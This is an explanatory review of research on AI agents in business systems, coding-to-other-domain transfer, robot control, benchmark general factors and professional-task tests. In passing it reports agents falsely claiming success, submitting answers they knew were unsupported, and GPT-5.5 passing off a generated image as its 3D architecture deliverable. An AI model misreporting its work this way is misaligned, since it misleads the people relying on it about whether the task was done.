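One task required the agent to order only from American vendors. Odoo has a country field for each vendor, but the agent ignored it and wrote a program that counted a vendor as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. This filter would accept a Canadian firm called Northern Steel and reject an Ohio firm called Lakeside Metals. Ivanov and colleagues call this a lazy heuristic, because the agent understood the rule but wrote code that did not enforce it.

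In another case, the agent wrote sensible code but invented a fact about the business. Its job was to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that these boards must be in a fridge, found no fridge in the stock records and concluded that someone had already thrown them away, when they were in the warehouse with the others.

The agent also sometimes did not apply a rule at all. For example, it split an employee's holiday into separate days although the policy required consecutive ones. In harder purchasing tasks, it looked up delivery times correctly but did not use them in its decision.

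The fourth failure was overconfidence. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback. A misspelt field name produces an immediate error, and Odoo rejects a badly formed record. But Odoo accepts an order from a Canadian vendor, because the rule against it appeared only in the agent's instructions.

They also suspect that training on code makes the problem worse. In programming exercises, a program that runs and passes its tests is usually correct, so a model may learn to treat running without errors as proof of success. They did not test this, which would require comparing models with different amounts of training on code. A company can turn some of these silent mistakes into errors, for instance by making the system refuse foreign vendors, but it has to add such rules one at a time.

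### Newer models on larger tests

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. Two of the same researchers later built ERP-Bench, a much larger test on Odoo, described in *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026). They generated each of its 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks from a mathematical description that a solver can work out exactly, so they know the best possible result. They ran five models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which worked by writing code, using a web browser, or looking at the screen and clicking.

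Across 15,000 attempts, the agents met every constraint 25.9% of the time and found the best possible result 17.4% of the time. These averages include both strong and weak models. Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts when it worked through code, and GPT-5.5 did better. The agents' main difficulty was meeting all the constraints at once. When they did, they usually came close to the best result, and their decisions scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for quality.

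The coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones at least once in five attempts. The checking program applied about 56 checks to an average easy task and 123 to a hard one. If an agent passed each check 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all of them on 0.99⁵⁶ ≈ 57% of the easy tasks and 0.99¹²³ ≈ 29% of the hard ones. Real checks are not independent, but with this many of them an agent can get nearly every detail right and still fail most of the hard tasks.

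Opus 4.7 did best when it worked by writing code, although none of the tasks was about programming. It solved 60.7% of them through code, 44.3% through the browser and 38.3% through the screen. The cost per task was $5.37 through code, $76.88 through the browser and $32.71 through the screen. The three harnesses also differed in other ways, so this is a comparison of whole systems, not just of code, browser and screen use.

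*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that were available in September 2026. The researchers simulated a food-delivery company in New York with 81 million orders and put its records into a database of 235 tables. The 210 tasks include forecasting costs, banning fraudulent accounts and dividing up bonuses for couriers. Because the company is simulated, the researchers can score a decision by its consequences. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 34.8% of the tasks and averaging 59.5 points out of 100.

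Many of the failed attempts used sound methods on the wrong problem. In one group of tasks, the agent had to cut $9.6 million from the annual budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra estimated how many extra hours of work each bonus bought and cut the bonuses that bought the fewest. But the company pays couriers these bonuses to avoid surge pay, the extra money it otherwise has to offer them. The plan lost $86,281, while cutting every bonus by the same proportion would have saved $0.40 million. Opus 5.5 worked out what the bonuses were for and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. When the prompt explained the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned that the company had withheld some of them at random, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. The agents therefore failed largely because they lacked context that a new employee could get by asking a colleague.

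Overconfidence remained a problem in these newer models. One task required monthly counts of the location reports that the couriers' app had sent. The app sends one every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only one an hour, and 46 of 47 completed runs got every monthly figure wrong. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count did not establish the answer, but submitted the count anyway. In the forecasting tasks, the models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time but did so only 44.8% of the time.

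Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each model once per task at each setting, and they warn that the scores don't estimate performance on a real company's data. Their database has no outdated tables or conflicting figures, and the consultants who helped design it called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. The results also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they may understate what newer models can do.

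### Training on office work and testing on software

If office work and programming share some underlying skill, training on office work should also make a model better at programming. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues tested this in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), using an open 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on 363 long tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and calendars, none of which involved software engineering. They first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, then used reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the share of a task's criteria that the model met.

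After training, the model solved 26.3% of the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which come from real software projects, up from 20.5%, a net gain of about 42 problems. The trained model solved 77 problems it had previously failed, so it must have failed about 35 it had previously solved. If training had made no difference, a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.0001). On 40 office tasks kept out of training, the model's score rose from 10% to 27.5%.

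The model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts at the software problems, up from 37.5%, and the average number of lines it added to a project fell from 416 to 112. Ritchie and colleagues argue that long tasks teach a model to choose sensible intermediate goals, gather the right information, keep the original requirements in mind and check that the work is done.

In the paired examples, the untrained model made similar mistakes in both kinds of work. In a library task, it read part of a spreadsheet, saved a list of 44 books and checked only that the list looked right. The trained model compared two views of the full catalogue, each with 347 records in the relevant category, before relying on it. In a software task, the untrained model replaced some functions and confirmed that the new ones existed, but never searched for code that still used the old ones. The trained model found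 that code and updated it.

All the researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that a few hundred expert-written tasks can improve a model well beyond their own subject. The experiment also leaves other explanations open, some of which Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge. There was only one training run, and the gain could come partly from greater persistence, better instruction-following, or general working habits that the model picked up by imitating Kimi. The training may also have involved code, because the paper mentions shortcuts tied to particular spreadsheet libraries, which suggests that the agents handled some files by writing scripts.

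### A way of finishing work

Three members of the same team followed this in October with a study of training on code. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks from Surge AI's own collections. Most of these tasks asked for a change to an existing software project. For those, the reward was

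reward = share of the new checks passed, if every existing test still passes; otherwise 0

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature scores zero. If the reward were pass-or-fail, a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all eight attempts in 43% of its groups of eight, and those groups would give it no training signal. Partial credit still separates better failures from worse ones.

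| Coding benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features for existing projects) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (builds lasting several hours) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

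The overall improvement is statistically significant, though some individual gains are small in absolute terms, such as SWE-Marathon's rise from one task to five. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revised version of Terminal-Bench 3. The 4.7-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is slightly smaller than the 5.8 points from office training, but this doesn't show that office tasks are better practice for programming, because the two studies started from very different models.

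Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model gained "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of any subject. Their best evidence is that the model was already close to succeeding before training, when its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 listed requirements, the untrained model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model got them right. When the trained model had to write a decompression program with no reference tool to check against, it first wrote a compressor to produce test files. Its median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98.

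Because the researchers trained and tested the model on code, this study can't show whether it learned a general way of finishing work or just got better at programming. They also mostly read attempts at tasks that the model had failed before training and passed afterwards, so the later attempts were bound to lack the old faults. The office study is better evidence for their explanation, since knowledge of spreadsheets and calendars is unlikely to help anyone repair a software project.

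Research on smaller models suggests that the skills involved are more concrete than a general habit of finishing the job. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, trained coding models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to imitate successful attempts at simple exercises, such as finding a particular function in a large project. This raised the larger model's score by 25.4 points on fixing reported bugs, 7.9 on writing tests and 5.1 on building libraries. In one exercise, the model had to find the cause of a bug and leave a plan for fixing it as a comment in the code. The exercise did not transfer effectively when the model only had to state the plan in a message, although a general habit of finishing the job shouldn't depend on where the model writes its plan.

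Both results make sense if training mainly teaches a model the skills it lacks. The 7-billion-parameter model often failed at editing files even after training on bug-fixing, so it benefited from editing exercises. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model often did not test its work, so practice at checking would help it in any subject. A direct test would train one copy of a model on office work and another on an equal amount of software work, then test both copies on both kinds of work. Neither Surge AI study did this. The October study came closest to testing code training on other work by using Terminal-Bench 3, which includes tasks in science and media.

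### From screens to robots

The same approach can extend beyond office software. A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and sends mouse clicks and key presses. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, reasoned that such an agent could act in a physical space if a program showed the space on a screen with buttons for moving through it. They wrote such a program for each of four competitions at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision and entered the same agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, in all four.

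| Competition | Task | Place | Agent's score | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Find the part of a 3D scan to touch, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that match a description | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav | Reach a destination by talking to a guide | 3rd | 65.3 | not given |
| VLNVerse | Follow directions through a 3D scene | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

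These are strong results for an agent that its makers did not adapt to each competition. However, the tasks involved scans, simulated spaces and videos, and none required moving a physical robot. The programs also used specialised models. In the video task, the agent clicked on an object and another model traced its outline through the video. In OpenSUN3D, one helper model had trained on the competition's dataset. The results are better evidence that a general agent can operate specialised tools than that it can replace them.

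Aggarwal and Welleck also gave the agent the same operations as text commands, and its scores stayed within four points of those it achieved through the screen. Code had a much larger advantage in ERP-Bench, perhaps because the coding agents there could write whole programs, while Aggarwal and Welleck's text commands did only what the buttons did.

How well models control a robot's body depends even more on the interface. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic let models set the forces in a robot's joints, write a control program, train a controller, or give instructions to one that had already been trained. Models that controlled the joints themselves mostly failed. When they directed the hand of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, the best model completed 5.5% of tasks. None could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers paused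 the simulation while the models were thinking, because controlling a walking robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models could issue at most 0.4.

Berman and colleagues also tried to separate a model's skill from its familiarity with a task. Standard exercises such as balancing a pendulum appear often in pretraining data, so the researchers invented a pinball-like game that no model could have seen. Most older and newer models did about equally well on their first attempt at either task, but the newer models improved much more on later attempts. This suggests that the newer models' advantage was mainly in learning from feedback, which a coding agent's loop exploits.

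Robot control improved quickly in the months after that study. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for its skill at operating computers. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that its 3D modelling led people to wonder whether it could control robots too. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, and after five tries it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The employee works on robotics, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the success could reflect training on robotics as well as transfer from other domains.

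In a more systematic test, the robotics company XDOF had models control a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose in two months from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed for the purpose, but adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. An MIT essay, *Robot-Use Agents*, also warns that language models may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where safety is at stake.

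Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the broadest test so far. Models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera, using the kind of harness that programmers use for coding agents. Each model practises a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes in different rooms, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

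GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, tasks few people would expect a language model to be trained on. The harness makes the work more like programming, though, because a model can write a routine for pressing a piano key and reuse it in every room. Handling loose objects was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

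## Whether models that are better at code are better at everything

If skill at code is a sign of broad ability, models that are better at code should also be better at science questions, puzzles and office work. Researchers can check this without training a model, because companies and independent testers publish scores for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks. The method comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. The equivalent for language models is a general factor, a single quantity that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks.

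### An example with four models

The test starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Science | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 60 |

To compare two benchmarks, researchers rank the models on each and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

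Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. With 1 as the worst rank, models A to D rank 1, 3, 2, 4 on code and 1, 2, 4, 3 on maths. The differences are 0, 1, −2 and 1, and their squares add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Science has a correlation of 0.8 with both code and maths.

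Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. Using the ranks, this first component has weights of 0.64 for science and 0.54 each for code and maths, and it accounts for 78% of the variation. All three weights are positive and similar in size, so the component acts as a general factor, with model A lowest and model D highest. The second component accounts for another 20% of the variation. Its weights are +0.71 for code, −0.71 for maths and zero for science, so it measures whether a model is relatively better at code or maths. Model C, which ranks first at maths and third at code, is at the maths end.

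Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so researchers usually compare their components with those from random tables of the same shape and trust only the ones that are clearly larger.

### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, computed rank correlations for pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another field almost as well as on one in the same field.

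Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding and science scores in a small study of 34 models from ten companies. The correlation between SWE-bench Verified (coding) and GPQA Diamond (science) was 0.72. On average, a model that scored ten points higher on the coding benchmark scored about five points higher on the science questions. The relationship is loose, and a prediction of a single model's science score from its coding score could easily be off by 16 points.

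Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose model A in the invented table came out in 2023 and the other three came out together in 2026. Removing A changes the correlation between code and maths from 0.4 to −0.5. Among the three newer models, those better at code tend to be worse at maths, but including A hides this because it is bad at everything.

Real data have the same problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a single capability score for each of 757 models, and the score has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to correlate for this reason. In Amin's data, the correlation between code and science was above 0.87 within each company that had at least four models, higher than across companies. Amin takes this as a sign of how each company trains its models,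 but steady improvement from one release to the next would produce the same result.

Researchers can remove the time trend by fitting each benchmark's scores to release date and keeping only how far each model falls above or below the trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. The main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop includes zero, but the drop grew to 24.1 points when Zhu counted each model once instead of once per reasoning setting.

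Release date therefore explains part of the general factor but probably not most of it. Among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one benchmark still tend to do better on others. Adjusting for release date may also remove too much, since newer models really are more capable.

### The component called Claudiness

In 2025 Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on scores from benchmarks created in 2023 or later for Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight (0.30), followed by the coding test Aider polyglot (0.29) and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition (0.28). SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, had a weight of 0.23. On this component, coding benchmarks are ordinary indicators of general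 capability.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant against random data. These seven benchmarks accounted for over 80% of its weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Jobs in a simulated software company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
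| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham thought a high score on this component seemed to mean that a model was good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. Burnham called the component "Claudiness" and attributed it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, which apparently had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

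None of the seven benchmarks is a pure programming benchmark. The four positive ones all require a model to take many actions and respond to the results. One explanation is that practice as a coding agent carried over to operating a desktop, which would be transfer. Another is that Anthropic also trained its models to operate computers, which would be coverage. Benchmark scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

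According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude, including recent ones, did better on software engineering than their overall level would predict. Their shortfall in mathematics may be fading, as it had shrunk to less than a point on Epoch AI's scale for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Amin also found that Anthropic's models leaned towards code and Google's towards science. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points towards science when it used more computing to answer, so a model's apparent specialism can depend on its settings.

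In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) took a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, of which only 23% was filled in, hid some of the known scores, and predicted them from the rest. Two components gave the best predictions, and their final method was typically within 4.6 points of the true score. All 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the first component. Predictions did not get measurably worse when they hid all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted, so scores in other fields contained most of the information needed to predict a score in coding or mathematics.

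Their second component had coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and agentic web search at the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the coding end. Both studies separate code from advanced mathematics, but they place different agentic tasks on the same side as the Claude models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite work by Zhang and colleagues that links this second component to how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark measures. If that is right, the differences that remain after accounting for general capability partly reflect what each model was trained on.

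### Why one component can dominate without transfer

Burnham gives two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves this ability improves its model at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and companies have to work on each one. They do so because customers want models that can do many things.

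Benchmark scores would look nearly the same whether or not training on code improves other skills. If a company adds programming problems and legal documents to its training data for each new model, scores on code and law will rise together even if practice at one never helps with the other. A correlation across finished models therefore can't show transfer. The controlled experiments are better evidence, and they found modest and uneven gains outside the trained domain.

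Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent view, because a company's focus on one area left another behind. Companies' spending on specialised training environments for particular industries might be stronger evidence, although skills learned in those environments could still transfer well. If the contingent view is right, progress can continue across many fields, but "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." The middle form of the claim leads to the same prediction.

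Models built specially for code can be better at code without being better at everything, because their makers did not try to improve everything at once. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that training these models to do well on coding benchmarks worsens their more general performance. The general factor reflects a market dominated by companies that want their models to do everything well.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

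Models are seldom tested on the same set of benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being useful when every new model scores close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, much as chess players and chess puzzles can both have ratings. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on this method and used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

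Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the formula gives 50%. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A statistical procedure estimates all three together from the published scores, and the scale is fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

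The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty (145.4), but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for WeirdML.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI both correspond to a capability of 150. If a model with that ARC-AGI score got 39% on WeirdML instead, its WeirdML result would correspond to 140, and its index would fall between 140 and 150. The index would not show that the model is better at puzzles than at machine learning. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number is "over-simplified", and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

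Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the first two keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate a model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than at the other things the index covers. But the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace, so these indices can't show whether code has pulled ahead of other fields or whether they are catching up. Knowing that is important for judging whether broad ability merely shows up in code first.

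The answer also depends on which benchmarks are used. Epoch AI tries to choose diverse and economically valuable ones, but each must produce a score between 0 and 1, so its index excludes tests that rate models by head-to-head votes. Work that is hard to score, such as advising a grieving family or negotiating a lease, is unlikely to appear in any such collection. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, and attributed this partly to many of the benchmarks measuring the same thing. Testing other abilities can reveal separate factors, as in *AGC-Bench* (2026), which identified a creativity factor across 83 models that remained after controlling for reasoning ability.

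### Whether one dimension is enough

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since, as companies began to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80% among seven models from the next six months and 64% among four later models, including the first reasoning models.

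Four models are too few to support the last step, and Krakauer says the second factor that seems to appear in this period can't be confirmed statistically. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would also produce a first component of roughly 60%, so the 64% is almost no evidence of how these models' abilities are related.

Krakauer also removes the first component from five benchmarks and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the negative average is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The first component is close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, so subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to about zero. The correlations among five such remainders must average about −0.25.

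Within those remainders, HumanEval, the coding test, correlates with school word problems (+0.53), and competition mathematics correlates with GPQA (+0.59). This could be a split between carrying out routine procedures and reasoning through hard problems, as Krakauer suggests, or between easy and hard tests, since models reach the top of the easy ones first. The same problem affects another of Krakauer's results, a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. It rests on a small number of models, and if most of them were near HumanEval's maximum, their scores varied too little to show much correlation.

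The number of factors can depend on the shape of the scoring curve. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found a main factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and rose with model size. After Kearns allowed for size and for scores that follow a logistic curve, the main factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size. However, a version with the logistic curve and no allowance for size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the split seems to come mostly from the curve.

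Zhu's study tested how well factors predict benchmark scores, rather than how many factors there are. Four of its 12 benchmarks were meant to represent paid or agentic work, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on these four, and three factors explained 81%. Under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the four did not form a separate factor. With a different family of prediction methods, the simple average did slightly better than three factors, but those methods fitted the data less well. For anyone choosing a model for professional work, the general factor is therefore a good guide to benchmark results, and using more factors adds a little.

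Comparing models with people gives a stronger reason to use more than one dimension. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ability scale can account for both. A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore estimates four abilities for each model and each group of people: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-dimensional version did.

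In that extension, SWE-Bench Pro falls on the same axis as the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on paid freelance projects. Models that are better at repairing large software projects therefore tend to be better at other long jobs too, by more than a single score that also covered science questions would predict. The axes are tentative. Only 6% of the table had scores, and repeated fits gave the same axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new model probably improves on the previous one in its family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis.

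A general factor also describes differences between models, not how good any of them are. Dividing every maths score in the invented table by ten would leave the ranks, correlations and components unchanged, but the best model would score only 7% in maths. The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates tasks on 18 predefined abilities, points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. Models that are better at code could also be better at law, medicine and housework, and still be too poor at all three to be useful.

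## What tests show outside programming

A general factor ranks models against one another, but it doesn't show whether the best model's floor plan or legal memo is good enough to use. Several tests compare models with a fixed standard, such as a professional's finished work or a question that almost anyone can answer.

### Paid freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had bought from freelancers. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project on average.

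The agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce finished work. Human evaluators compare this with a paid professional's work on the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good, with no partial credit.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
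| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the rise comes from better harnesses. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers ran the mid-2026 models inside the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They let the models click and type in more than 30 professional applications, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and had a second agent criticise each draft until the first agent fixed it or the budget ran out. Harness changes are a less likely explanation for the latest jump, from 43 projects with Fable 5.1 to 99 with Fable 5.2, two versions of one company's model.

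The published examples show what the July models got right and wrong in three kinds of project:

- **Jewellery design.** The client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless.
- **Animation.** The agent had to make a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company from nothing but a recorded voice-over. Newer models produced smoother movement that matched the audio better.
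- **Architecture.** Floor plans became more accurate with each model. GPT-5.5 also submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

None of Fable 5's three deliverables would have satisfied a client. The Center for AI Safety says that current models finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes but still cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

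The fake bathroom also shows why the testers still pay people to grade. They built an automated judge, a frontier agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work, and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work where human evaluators accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where they accepted 8.3%. A judge that can't operate 3D software well will miss a fault that appears only in the 3D file. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so model-graded scores for this kind of work are better for comparing models than for deciding whether to use one.

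Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new model's scores beside its predecessor's on many tests, so readers can roughly compare progress in code with progress elsewhere.

| Kind of work | Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Coding | FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 31.4% | 51.4% |
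| Reading charts | Chartography | 44.8% | 73.4% |
| Simulated robots | RoboDojo Sim | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.1 (part) | 83.5% | 89.3% |

The gains outside code were mostly as large as those in code, though points on different tests aren't equivalent and Anthropic chose which tests to publish. This fits the view that broad ability appears first in code, but Anthropic may also have trained the model separately on each kind of work.

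### Professional tasks with clear instructions

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and nurses. Experienced workers in each occupation compare a model's work with a colleague's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model completed 2.5% of projects.

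Both tests use real professional work and human judges, so their results probably differ because of the tasks. GDPval's tasks usually call for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which models produce easily. They are also shorter than the freelance projects, many of which need a 3D model, video or audio. Depending on the test, it would be fair to report either that AI matches professionals on most tasks or that it fails at nearly all of them.

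Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with outcomes that a program can verify. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9%, and its average score, which includes partial credit, is 77.4%. The four best models come from four companies and are within four tasks of each other, so no single developer's approach to training explains the result.

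A model can lead outside programming without leading in it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology, finance and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they call it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it reached a record level in mathematics but was behind Fable 5.1 on software. These results count against the strong form of the claim, but less so against the middle form, since Kan and colleagues deliberately chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, and companies are likely to train hardest in those.

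In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on 11 tasks from the jobs of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the models by the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

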